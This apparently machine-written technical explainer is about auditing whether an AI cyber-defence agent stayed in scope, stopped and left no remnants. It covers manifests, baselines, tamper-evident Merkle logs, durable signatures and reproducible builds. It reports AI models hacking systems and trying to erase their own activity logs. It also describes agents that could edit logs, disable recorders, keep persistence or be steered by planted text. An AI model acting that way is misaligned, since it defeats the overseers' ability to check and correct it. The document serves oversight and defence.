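# Verifying that an automated cyber-defence intervention ended and left nothing behind

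## What has to be shown

An automated cyber-defence intervention is a bounded set of actions that an automated tool takes on computers to remove or block a threat. The tool may delete malware (a program someone has secretly put on a machine to do harm), close the hole it came in through, or cut a machine off from the network. Such interventions already happen. In April 2026 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent a prepared series of commands to routers that a Russian military intelligence unit had taken over. After an intervention, somebody has to report what the tool did, often to people whose computers it changed and who did not watch it work.

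How hard that report is to check depends on the tool. A reviewer can read every command in a fixed script before it runs. A self-spreading program copies itself from machine to machine. Malicious ones are called worms, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its 2013 guide to handling malware as self-contained programs that replicate themselves and usually run without anyone starting them. A defensive program could spread the same way, but whoever released it would no longer have a complete list of where its copies had gone.

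An AI agent chooses its own steps. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) set agents to defend a test network of 37 virtual machines against a two-hour automated attack. Each agent had two commands, one to switch a machine off and one to block its traffic to other parts of the network, and at every step it decided which command to use and where. A reviewer who reads the two commands beforehand can learn what kinds of thing can happen, but not which machines will be off by the end of the second hour.

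Agents that run on language models can choose from a much wider range of actions, and some designers restrict which of those choices are carried out. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) treats the model as untrusted. The model may investigate and file a report in a fixed format, but separate code carries out the action it requests only if that action is on a list written in advance. Of 18 trials against a simulated attack, 13 ended in a valid network block, four in a report that the code rejected as malformed, and one in a decision to do nothing. The list limits the kind of action but does little to limit the target. The prototype checked only after each run whether the address the agent wanted to block had appeared in the evidence it had seen, so it could have blocked the wrong address.

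### An invented hospital case

In this invented case, a hospital group owns 4,000 computers, some of them infected with malware called Dunlin. The group authorises a security company to use an AI agent from 22:00 to 04:00 to find and remove Dunlin. The agent gets one administrator account for the night. Both sides agree in writing that two changes will stay: a patch on every computer to fix the faulty program that let Dunlin in, and a rule in the hospital's firewall to block the address from which Dunlin received commands. Shortly before 04:00, the agent reports that it found Dunlin on 212 computers and removed it, made the two agreed changes, deleted its own files and shut down.

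The security company is the operator, which launches the intervention and is responsible for it. The hospital group is the system owner. An auditor from outside the operator has to judge whether the report is true.

### The three claims

The report contains three claims that need different evidence. The scope claim is that the agent acted only as described. The stop claim is that it has ended. The no-remnant claim is that it left nothing behind except what the two sides had agreed. None of these is a claim that the clean-up worked. If Dunlin is still on ten machines, the operator has done the job badly, but all three claims can still be true.

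A single action outside the description refutes the scope claim. The agent might have deleted a file that had nothing to do with Dunlin, or opened a patient record along the way. Opening a record may change nothing on the disk, so an inspection of the machines the next morning could easily miss it. A complete list of the agent's actions during the six-hour run would settle the question, if the auditor had good reason to believe that the list was complete.

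A login from the agent's account at 04:30 would refute the claim that the agent stopped at 04:00, and so would a scheduled job that restarts it next Tuesday. The claim can be confirmed only if it covers a fixed period. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can refute a prediction that something will happen unless it specifies an interval. For example, years without a theft don't refute the prediction that a thief will guess a six-character bank password, because the theft may still come. For the same reason, nobody could ever confirm that the agent will never act again. But people watching the network can check whether it acted in the thirty days after 04:00, within the limits of what they can see.

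The no-remnant claim is the hardest to prove because no finite search can establish it. A single leftover item refutes it, provided the auditor can show that the agent left the item, rather than Dunlin or a hospital technician three years ago. Herley describes the same asymmetry for security in general, where an observation can show that a system is insecure but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

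An auditor could in principle read every byte of a disk, but would also have to know which bytes should be there, on machines that staff and software updates change every day. The auditor would also have to look beyond the disk. NIST's guide warns that a backup can capture malware, so that restoring the backup restores the malware too, and that an infected memory stick can lie in a drawer for years before somebody plugs it in. Anything an agent leaves behind can persist in the same ways. Searching the hospital's computers would also not find the copy of a password that the operator took during the night, because that copy is stored elsewhere.

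Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives a further reason, which more searching does not fix. Any check tests for a concrete definition of the flaw, and that definition may be too narrow. In 2023, researchers found that a picture-cropping tool in Google's Android system since 2018 had left the removed part of the picture in the file and only marked it as cropped. A tester who looked at the picture would have passed the tool. An agent that "deletes" its files can fail in the same way. Böhme's other example is seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of mathematical proof, including a proof that it keeps data confidential. The Spectre attack later showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in running time, which the proof did not rule out. Böhme writes that every check will miss some flaws, but that this is no argument against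 checking.

The auditor therefore cannot verify the no-remnant claim as the operator words it, only the weaker claim that a specified search of specified places, with a known chance of finding a given kind of remnant, found none. Herley discusses a similar substitution, in which people check whether a system meets a list of goals. A system can meet all of them and still fail when an attacker does something the list did not foresee. Herley also notes that new worries can always be grounds for adding a check, but no observation is ever grounds for removing one, so an auditor who has not fixed the extent of the search beforehand can always ask for another check.

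### Agreed changes and remnants

An intervention has left nothing behind if every change that remains is on the list both sides agreed to. Anything else it left is a remnant. NIST's guide counts repairing the weakness that let malware in as part of removing it, so a proper clean-up often changes a machine permanently. The hospital's patch and firewall rule are lasting changes, but they are not remnants because both sides agreed to them. A second firewall rule that blocks some other address would be a remnant, even if the hospital were glad to have it.

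Some remnants are dangerous, such as persistence and backdoors. Persistence is any arrangement that lets a program or its controller survive a restart, a clean-up or the loss of its first way in, such as a scheduled job that later restarts the agent. A backdoor is a hidden way to regain access or control, though NIST's guide uses the word more narrowly for a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port. Other remnants are harmless, such as an empty folder or half an installer, but the agreed list has to cover them too. The agent's logins will probably have left entries in the machines' event records. If the list omits those entries, the no-remnant claim will be false on nearly every machine, and a real alarm will be hard to pick out.

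The word "temporary" can describe the tool, its access or its effects, and these may end at different times. Suppose the agent's program is gone from every machine by 04:00 but its administrator account still works. Anyone who kept the password can get back in, which is called re-entry. Or the hospital may close the account on time while a copy of the program keeps running on a laptop that somebody took home.

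An intervention's effects can outlast both the tool and its access, and sometimes they should. The agents that Nyberg and colleagues tested blocked traffic by adding firewall rules, which can stay in force long after the program that added them has gone. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for AI defenders in several tiers, considers an attacker who has stolen the password of the domain Administrator, the account that controls a whole Windows network. It concludes that no autonomous system can safely reset that account during an incident, so the defender can only restrict access. Lifting the restriction too early lets the attacker back in with the stolen password, but keeping it indefinitely increasingly disrupts the organisation's own work.

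Each entry on the agreed list should therefore include either an end date or the name of the person who will decide when it ends. Under NIST's guide, management makes the decision to lift such restrictions, on the advice of the technical team. A block still in place after its agreed date is a remnant, even if the block itself hasn't changed.

### Who can see what, and who can falsify it

None of the parties sees everything, and each of them could falsify something.

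| Party | Sees | Does not see | Could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the security company) | The agent's program, its instructions and its record of the run | The hospital's machines, once its access has ended | The record, the report, and the copy of the program it shows to others |
| System owner (the hospital group) | Its machines, network traffic and backups | The operator's own systems, including any password copied there | The state of the machines before the auditor arrives |
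| Auditor | What the other two hand over, and what it collects itself | Earlier events that nobody recorded | Its own findings |

The operator has the clearest motive to misreport, since it is reporting on its own work. It can bring in outsiders to check that work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company did this after its models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the system owner isn't neutral either. A hospital IT department, for example, might find it convenient to blame the agent for an old fault in the hospital's own systems.

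An operator could pass on a false record in good faith, because software on the machines may have tampered with the evidence. NIST's guide advises investigators to examine an infected computer with tools from a protected, verified kit, because malware may have altered the computer's own security tools so that they no longer report it. An AI agent might also tamper with evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or alter their own activity logs in internal tests.

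### Six basic terms

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from the entire contents of a file. NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* compares it to a fingerprint. If the method is sound, finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible, so the hospital can store a file's hash on Monday, calculate it again on Wednesday, and learn whether the file has changed, though not who changed it or why.

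A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a particular secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from that holder and has not been altered since. NIST's *digital signature* entry adds that the signer cannot easily deny having signed it. A valid signature does not show that the contents are true, so if the operator signs a false report, the signature will still pass the hospital's check.

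A log is a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks, such as logins, program starts and file deletions. Ordinary logs are files that an administrator can often edit. The hospital's agent had an administrator account, so it may have been able to edit the logs of its own actions.

A credential is anything that proves a right to enter, such as a password, a key file or a digital token. It can be copied without altering the original, so it is hard to rule out re-entry by inspecting the machines.

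Firmware is the software and data stored in a computer's hardware, beneath the operating system, and wiping the disk does not remove it. Most current computers accept firmware updates from software, and a tool with enough control of the machine may be able to change the firmware the same way. The definition in NIST's *firmware* entry, that programs cannot rewrite firmware while they run, is therefore too reassuring for these computers.

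A false negative occurs when a detection tool misses something it is meant to detect. If a search finds 90 of every 100 remnants of some kind, the other ten are false negatives, and the results for the machines they are on look the same as those for clean machines.

Checking the report starts before the agent runs, when the parties set its limits, record the state of the machines, set up a log that the agent cannot change, and inspect the tool. After the run, investigators reconstruct what the agent did, search the machines, including their firmware, and watch for signs that it has returned. The auditor then works out how much a clean search proves and gives a verdict.

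## Setting limits, recording the starting state and keeping a log the tool cannot change

An auditor can check the agent's actions only against limits written before the run, because limits that the operator writes the next morning will fit whatever happened. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the starting state of the machines or the record of the night later, either. Most of the evidence for the scope claim therefore depends on work that the hospital and the security company finish before 22:00.

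### The action manifest

An action manifest is a list, fixed in advance, of what the tool may touch, change and leave changed. A short one for the hospital might look like this.

| Entry | Hospital's manifest |
|---|---|
| Targets | The 4,000 computers on the attached inventory, by serial number, and the hospital firewall. Backup servers and the machines that store logs are off limits. |
| Permitted commands | List running programs and scheduled jobs. Calculate a file's hash. Stop a program and delete its file if the hash is on the attached list of Dunlin files. Delete a scheduled job that starts such a file. Install the attached patch. Add one firewall rule to block the attached address. Delete the agent's own files. |
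| Data it may read | Program files, scheduled jobs and event records. No patient records, mail or stored passwords. |
| Lasting changes | The patch, until the manufacturer's next version replaces it. The firewall rule, until the network manager removes it, with a review after 90 days. Entries in event records, until the hospital's usual deletion date. The removal of Dunlin's files and jobs, permanently. |
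| Expiry | 04:00. The hospital's login system disables the agent's account then, whether or not the agent has reported. |
| Stop conditions | The duty manager orders a stop. A computer in intensive care stops responding. Five computers fail to restart after the patch. The log store receives nothing for two minutes. |

The commands are deliberately narrow. An instruction to "remove Dunlin" would let the agent decide what counts as Dunlin, whereas a simple program can check whether a file's hash is on a list. But a hash matches only an exact copy. If Dunlin differs slightly from machine to machine, the agent will find versions it is not allowed to delete, and somebody at the hospital will have to extend the list during the night. That does no harm as long as the log records the change with a time and a name.

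An entry in the manifest limits the agent only if something other than the agent enforces it. The hospital's login system can enforce the expiry time. The ban on patient records is harder to enforce, since an administrator account can usually open any file on a machine. While the agent holds that account's password, the ban works only if the agent obeys it. The hospital could narrow the account's rights, or a separate program could hold the password and carry out the agent's requests one at a time, after checking each against the manifest. The stop conditions also need an outside program that watches for them and can disable the account.

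A sudden stop can itself leave remnants, such as a half-installed patch, so the manifest should also name who will finish or reverse the work on any computer the agent was changing when it stopped.

Both sides then sign the manifest and give the auditor its hash before 22:00, so neither can swap in a more convenient version later. If a government runs the intervention, a court warrant may set the scope.

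### A manifest in working software

PocketAgents, in which separate code acts on a language model's requests, works much like this. Barbieri and colleagues define each agent with three data files: a manifest, a prompt that describes how to investigate, and a context file with facts about the network, such as which machines do which job. The manifest lists the type of alert that starts the agent, the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain, the model that runs it, and how many queries it may make. If the software already supports a new agent's actions, the agent needs no new code, so a reviewer can see how it differs from another agent by comparing their files.

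When an alert arrives, a dispatcher program starts the right agent. The agent's model can search a store of network and machine records but cannot write to it or run anything. It has to finish with a typed report, a form whose named fields each take one kind of value, such as a network address or a yes or no for whether there is an attack. The dispatcher checks that the report is there, that every required field holds the right kind of value, and that the manifest lists the requested action. If the report passes these checks and confirms an attack, separate code carries out the action.

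Four of the 18 trials ended in a rejection because the model's final answer contained no report. In three of them, the model wrote an analysis in ordinary prose and never produced a report. In the other, it produced eight reports along the way but none in its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues defend rejecting that one too, because an earlier report could contain a conclusion the model had since dropped. The drawback of this strictness is the damage an attacker can do when no block is applied. In all five trials without a block, the simulated attacker took over seven machines and stole four files. In the 13 with a block, it took over one machine and stole no files.

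A trial this small can show that the mechanism works from alert to firewall and that a malformed answer changes nothing on the network, but it can't give a reliable failure rate. Barbieri and colleagues attempted 36 runs, but in half of them the model provider rejected the request before the agent started. The other 18 runs tested six combinations of agent and model three times each, all against the same attack. They say that these counts do not support confidence intervals. The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 produced a block in six of six runs and GPT-4o mini in two of six, so we can't infer much about the models that operators would use now.

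All 13 blocks hit the attacker's address, but 13 is too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Even if the trials had been independent, a tool that picked the wrong address one time in five would still get 13 right in a row about 5% of the time. Every trial also contained a real attack, so the experiment did not measure how often an agent would block harmless traffic when there was no attack.

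The biggest gap in the evidence for the scope claim is that no model in these trials ever generated a request for an action outside its manifest, so the trials never tested the code for refusing such requests. An auditor could fill this gap with little effort by sending the dispatcher forbidden requests and checking whether it refuses them.

PocketAgents also lacks features that the hospital's manifest needs. It cannot set a block to end at a given time or require a second person's approval before blocking shared equipment. It assumes that the records the model reads are genuine, so an attacker could plant misleading text in them to steer the model towards the wrong target.

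One trial suggests that somebody should check whether anything legitimate uses an address before the hospital's firewall rule blocks it. In that trial, harmless monitoring data and the attacker's commands went to the same outside address, the data on port 9200 and the commands on port 8888. (A port is a number that separates different services at one address.) The agent blocked only the attacker's port, but the hospital's rule blocks a whole address.

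### The baseline

A baseline is a trusted record of a system's state before the intervention. Its most complete form is a disk image, a copy of every byte on a disk, including space that deleted files used to occupy. If each of the hospital's 4,000 computers holds 250 gigabytes, images of them all would fill a petabyte. File hashes for the whole hospital would take up only about 38 gigabytes, plus the file names, if each machine has 300,000 files and each hash is 32 bytes. But only an image can show what a changed file contained before, so the hospital might hash the files on every machine and take full images of only a sample.

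Several kinds of remnant are easy to miss in a list of files, so the baseline needs separate lists of:

- user accounts and the groups they belong to, since adding an old account to the administrators' group creates no new account
- keys and certificates that allow a login without a password
- scheduled jobs and programs that start automatically
- permissions in cloud services, where an outside application may have the right to read mail without any program on the hospital's computers
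- firewall rules and other network settings.

Repeating the lists helps to show when a change happened. In the test network that Nyberg and colleagues used, the machines sent details such as their user accounts and network interfaces to a central store at regular intervals. If the hospital did this every hour, an agent that started at 22:00 could not have created an account that first appeared in the 21:00 list.

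The hospital should make the baseline itself, or ask the auditor to, because the operator has an interest in what it contains. Disk images of hospital computers will include patient data, so the hospital should keep the images and, before the run, give the auditor only their hashes. If there is a dispute, the auditor can ask for an image and check that its hash matches the one received before the run.

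Dunlin is already on at least 212 of the machines, so the baseline in this case can't be a record of clean ones. Comparing the states before and after the run still shows what changed, but a machine that matches its baseline may have been compromised both times. An auditor who has only the match can conclude at most that nothing recorded in the baseline changed.

Malware can also distort the baseline during recording. Suppose Dunlin hides one of its files from every program that lists files through the operating system, so the file is missing from the baseline. Once the agent removes the part of Dunlin that hid the file, the file becomes visible, and in the comparison it looks like something the agent left. To avoid this, the hospital can start a sample of machines from a separate, trusted disk and read their internal disks from there, so that the infected system isn't running.

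If the security company's staff had access a week before the run, anything they left behind will be in the baseline and will look like the hospital's own in the comparison. The best baseline is therefore one recorded before the company first had access. If none exists, the auditor needs another reference, such as the software manufacturers' published hashes or a fresh installation of the same version. No manufacturer can supply a list of the hospital's accounts, keys and cloud permissions, so someone at the hospital has to go through them and confirm that each has an owner and a purpose.

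### Where to record the run

A baseline does not record actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The auditor needs a log of those actions, and what the log can contain depends on where the recorder is placed.

A recorder on the computer itself captures the most detail, including which program opened which file. But the agent, as an administrator there, could probably stop the recorder or edit its files. It is safer to put the recorder in a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An administrator inside a virtual machine normally can't reach the hypervisor, which can read that machine's disk and memory from outside. However, the hypervisor captures raw data that somebody has to translate back into files and programs, and it can't monitor ordinary desktop computers that don't run as virtual machines.

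Network recorders capture which machines connected, when, and how much data passed between them. They do not capture what the agent does within one machine, and encryption usually hides the content of the traffic. The identity provider, which checks logins for the whole organisation, records each time the agent's account logs in through it, even from a computer outside the hospital. It does not record what the agent does after logging in, or any use of accounts that exist on only one machine.

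Wherever the recorders are, their log has to be kept where the tool cannot reach it. AI models have already tried to erase their own activity logs in OpenAI's internal tests. Nyberg and colleagues kept their monitoring machines in a separate part of the network that neither the attacking nor the defending agents could enter. All but one of the other machines ran a program that forwarded events to a central store there. The program forwarded only events that matched at least one of a set of rules, so an action that no rule described would have left no record in the store.

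The hospital could copy this arrangement. A recorder on each computer would send every event immediately to a log store that accepts new entries but does not let the agent's account change or delete old ones. The store should not belong to the hospital's Windows domain, because a domain administrator might then be able to take it over. Each recorder should also number its messages and send one every few seconds, even when nothing is happening. The agent could still switch off a recorder, but the messages would stop, and the store would keep everything it had already received.

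The people who run the log store can still edit it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider an untrusted log keeper. Commercial "write-only" devices existed, but their security depended on the device working correctly. Crosby and Wallach wanted the log keeper to prove to outside auditors that a given entry is still in the log and that the log is consistent with what the auditors saw earlier. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that the keeper can still alter it but others can detect the alteration.

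### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Call the entries e1, e2, e3 and so on, and let H be a hash function. Start from an agreed value c0, and for each new entry calculate the hash of the previous result together with the entry:

c1 = H(c0, e1)
c2 = H(c1, e2)
c3 = H(c2, e3)

Each value depends on every entry so far. If somebody changes e1, c1 changes, and so does every later value. To change e1 without changing c3, they would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

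The chain is evidence only if someone outside has a copy of the latest value, because otherwise the log keeper can change e1 and recalculate all the later values in seconds. If the auditor received c3 during the night, any log the keeper shows later must produce c3 again. The keeper also can't remove entries from the end of the log undetected, unless those entries came after the last value the auditor received.

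To confirm that an early entry belongs to a long chain, the auditor has to recalculate every step from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach reported that their own design handled more than 1,750 events a second. At that rate, a six-hour run could produce 37.8 million entries, or about 9,450 for each of the hospital's computers. To check the first entry, an auditor would have to go through all 37.8 million and might see a great deal of confidential material.

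### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs. The log keeper hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, called the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, uses such trees for public logs of website certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity.

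Suppose the hospital's log has eight entries, all about computer 0417.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 22:00 | The agent's account logs in |
| e2 | 22:03 | The agent lists the running programs |
| e3 | 22:04 | It deletes a Dunlin file |
| e4 | 22:06 | It installs the patch |
| e5 | 22:09 | It opens a patient record |
| e6 | 22:10 | It deletes Dunlin's scheduled job |
| e7 | 22:12 | It deletes its own files |
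| e8 | 22:13 | The account logs out |

The manifest forbids the action in e5, so the operator has a reason to remove that entry. In the tree below, L1 is the hash of e1, and N12 is H(L1, L2). N14 is H(N12, N34) and covers entries 1 to 4. The root R8 is H(N14, N58).

```
                     R8
            /                 \
          N14                 N58
        /     \             /     \
      N12     N34         N56     N78
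      / \     / \         / \     / \
     L1 L2   L3 L4       L5 L6   L7 L8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor has the root R8 and wants to check e5. The log keeper hands over e5 and three hashes: L6, N78 and N14. The auditor then calculates:

L5 = H(e5)
N56 = H(L5, L6)
N58 = H(N56, N78)
R8 = H(N14, N58)

If the last result equals the root the auditor already has, the log contains e5 word for word, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading any other entry. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 37.8 million entries needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. A hospital should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who receives L6 could guess the contents of a short entry, hash the guess and see whether the result matches.

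A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the whole of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. After e6, at 22:10, the tree had only six entries and its root was R6 = H(N14, N56). Suppose the auditor received R6 then and R8 at 22:13. To prove that the two fit together, the log keeper hands over N14, N56 and N78, and the auditor checks two things:

R6 = H(N14, N56)
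R8 = H(N14, H(N56, N78))

If the log keeper deleted e5 at 22:11 and built a new tree, the new root would rest on different hashes. Unless the keeper could find two inputs with the same hash, the auditor's copy of R6 would allow only one value for N14 and one for N56, so no three hashes would pass both checks. The keeper would have no way to explain the failure. Under the IETF's specification, anyone who holds a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate was included, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log malfunctioned.

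### Missing entries, false entries and outside witnesses

If the recorder on computer 0417 had never sent e5, the log keeper would have built a tree from the other seven entries, and every proof would have worked. The proofs would also work with a false entry. If the agent writes its own account and describes opening a patient record as a search for Dunlin, the tree will preserve that description exactly. The proofs show that nobody altered the log after a certain moment, but not that it was complete or true at that moment. Crosby and Wallach's threat model has the same limits. It assumes that the machines sending in events are honest, and it protects only events from before the log keeper turned dishonest, a moment that outsiders don't know.

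Missing log entries are easier to detect when different people control the recorders. If the network recorder shows a large transfer from the patient database to computer 0417 at 22:09, and the computer's own log has nothing for that minute, the auditor knows that something is missing. This check works only for actions that more than one recorder can capture, and it fails if the same person controls both recorders.

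A dishonest log keeper can also maintain two trees, giving the hospital the roots of the version with e5 and the auditor the roots of a version without it. Each version passes its own consistency checks, so the hospital and the auditor can detect this only by comparing roots. Outside witnesses can make that comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that receives every new root and signs it if it is consistent with the last one it saw. If the hospital and the auditor accept a root only when, say, four of five witnesses have signed it, the keeper can't get two conflicting roots accepted unless at least three witnesses sign both.

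The roots should go out often, because the log keeper can rewrite any entry that has arrived since the last root went out. One root a minute for six hours makes 360 roots, which take up less than 12 kilobytes.

A trusted timestamp shows that a root existed by a given time, such as 22:14. The log keeper sends the root, but not the log, to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The entries could still be older than they claim to be. To establish an earliest time for the roots as well, the auditor can publish a random number at 22:00 and require the first entry to include it. Nobody could have calculated the roots before 22:00 without knowing the number, though somebody could have drafted the text of the entries in advance.

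### Signatures that have to last

A dispute about the night's intervention might reach a court nine years later, when someone may be able to forge the signatures on the manifest, the roots and the timestamps. Most digital signatures in use depend on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. Anyone who learns to solve it can sign in another person's name, with any date.

This became a practical concern in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish their techniques. They said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer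 methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

Outsiders have had to guess which methods are weak, and some of the evidence points to signatures. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied the list of methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, wants its users to track down. According to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, he noticed that it includes two common signature methods, Ed25519 and those based on the curve P-256, but not the older RSA. He concluded that the first two are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but nobody has confirmed this.

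Browser makers are treating this as possible. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* sets 15 March 2027 as the date when Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers that sign with P-256. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-funded states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. Neither move means that forgery is easy, and Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, said in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) that nothing so far indicated a practical break of P-256.

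NIST responded on 3 December by repeating its confidence in the post-quantum standards. It said it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Under the timetable it had finalised in October, users could keep using the older signatures at their own risk after 2030, but not after 2035 (MeriTalk, *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*). An operator that signs a log today with one of those methods could follow that timetable and still have weak evidence in nine years.

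The hash chain and the Merkle tree are safer because they depend only on the hash function. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature methods, also depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are large, at least 7,856 bytes each, but at that size a log with 360 roots needs less than three megabytes of signatures. NIST's other finished post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, is based on mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems on 30 November, but a panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes in the standard, it would require more computation than known attacks. Biometric Update reports that the panel recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations. If the operator signs each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a forger has to break both.

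Older timestamps need renewal. Suppose the hospital has a timestamp T1 from 2026 with a P-256 signature. In 2027 it sends the root and T1 to a service that uses a post-quantum signature and receives a second timestamp, T2. In 2035 anyone can forge P-256 signatures, so T1 alone is no longer evidence of the root's date. But T2 is still sound, and it shows that T1 already existed in 2027. If nobody could forge P-256 signatures in 2027, T1 is genuine and the root dates from 2026. The hospital has to renew the timestamp again before each new signature method weakens.

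The argument holds only if the hospital renews its timestamps before the first forgery, and the December announcements make the date of that forgery uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding exactly when they made their discoveries, and another group may have found the same weaknesses earlier without announcing them. So the hospital should renew now rather than wait for NIST's new dates. It also helps if several witnesses stored the roots on the night itself, because a forger who can imitate every signature still can't change a 32-byte value in the archives of five separate organisations.

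If the hash function weakens, a forger might be able to construct a different log with the same root, so a new timestamp on the old root is not enough. Before such forgeries become feasible, the hospital has to hash all the original entries again with a stronger function and timestamp the new root. This requires keeping the complete log as well as the roots.

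## Inspecting the tool before it runs

The auditor can examine the tool before it runs, as well as checking the log afterwards for what it did during the night. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. An auditor who reads the source of the hospital's clean-up tool might find a command that creates an extra account. But the security company installs the binary, so the auditor also has to check that the binary came from that source.

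### Rebuilding the program

The obvious check is to compile the source again and compare hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, compiler and settings always produce a byte-for-byte identical file. Many builds aren't, because compilers may write the current time or a folder name into the binary, and some process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Any such difference changes the hash, and the auditor can't tell from the hashes alone whether the cause is a date or a backdoor.

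If a build is reproducible, several parties can compile the program separately, and an attacker has to corrupt all of them to avoid a mismatch. This helps against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious program on the build machine waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file, adding a backdoor to the finished product. Anyone who compiled the original source on a clean machine would have got a different hash. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes such checks, reports a demonstration in which a computer installs a package only after two independent rebuilders have sent signed confirmations. The hospital could set the same condition for the agent's program.

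Most suppliers could not meet that condition today. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software that runs in a protected area of a processor. The processor can send outsiders a signed hash of the software loaded there. The hash is of little use unless outsiders can trace it to source code. For 88 deployments, the developers had not published at least one of the things needed to do this: the source code, build instructions or a reference to compare the build with. Wilde and colleagues compiled 25 of the other 27 and matched the hash for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished information.

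The Linux distribution Debian does far better. In May 2026 it began to block new packages that others cannot reproduce, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026), though a follow-up message allowed for exceptions. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that rebuilders had by then reproduced over 98% of the packages for Debian's next version. The technical obstacles are well known, so the gap probably has more to do with priorities. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it at all. A hospital that wants a reproducible tool should therefore require it in the contract.

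The auditor should also rebuild the tool promptly and keep the compiler and libraries. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible. Only 15,831 (83.7%) still compiled.

A matching hash shows that the auditor's copy came from the source, but the company could still send the hospital a different copy. The company's signature doesn't prevent this, because the company can sign both copies. To guard against it, the company can enter the hash of every release in a public tamper-evident log, and the hospital's computers can refuse any program whose hash is missing. A special version for one customer would then need its own public entry, and the auditor could demand the source for it. The hash does not reveal the code, so a company that keeps its source secret can still use such a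 log and let the auditor rebuild the program in confidence.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a way around these inspections in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed that a binary can contain a backdoor that nobody could find in any source code, including the compiler's.

Thompson's attack relied on the C compiler being written in C, so that an older compiler translated each new one. He added a rule to the compiler's source that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, inserted code that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this rule, so he added a second one that inserted both rules whenever the compiler compiled a compiler. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted both rules from the source. The source was then clean, but every compiler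 built from it with the installed binary contained the rules again.

Ordinary rebuilding does not expose this backdoor, because if everyone uses the infected compiler, everyone gets the same infected file and the hashes match. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have planted a similar backdoor in other tools that handle programs, or even in the processor's microcode.

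Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake by Thompson made the group's compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. Attackers have since used simpler versions of the attack. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one estimate Wheeler cites.

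### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is to check the suspect compiler with a different one. He set out the method, which he credits to a suggestion by Henry Spencer, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2005 conference paper. Call the suspect compiler A, the source it supposedly came from s, and the second compiler T. The checker makes three binaries:

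A1 = s compiled with A
B1 = s compiled with T
B2 = s compiled with B1

The checker first compares A1 with A. If they differ, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and the checker has to find out why before going on. B1 will normally differ from A, because T translates the same source into different machine instructions. But if s is the source of A, then B1 and A are two translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. So B2, which B1 made from s, should match A byte for byte. A played no part in making B1 or B2, so it could not have inserted anything into them.

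Wheeler's argument rests on four assumptions:

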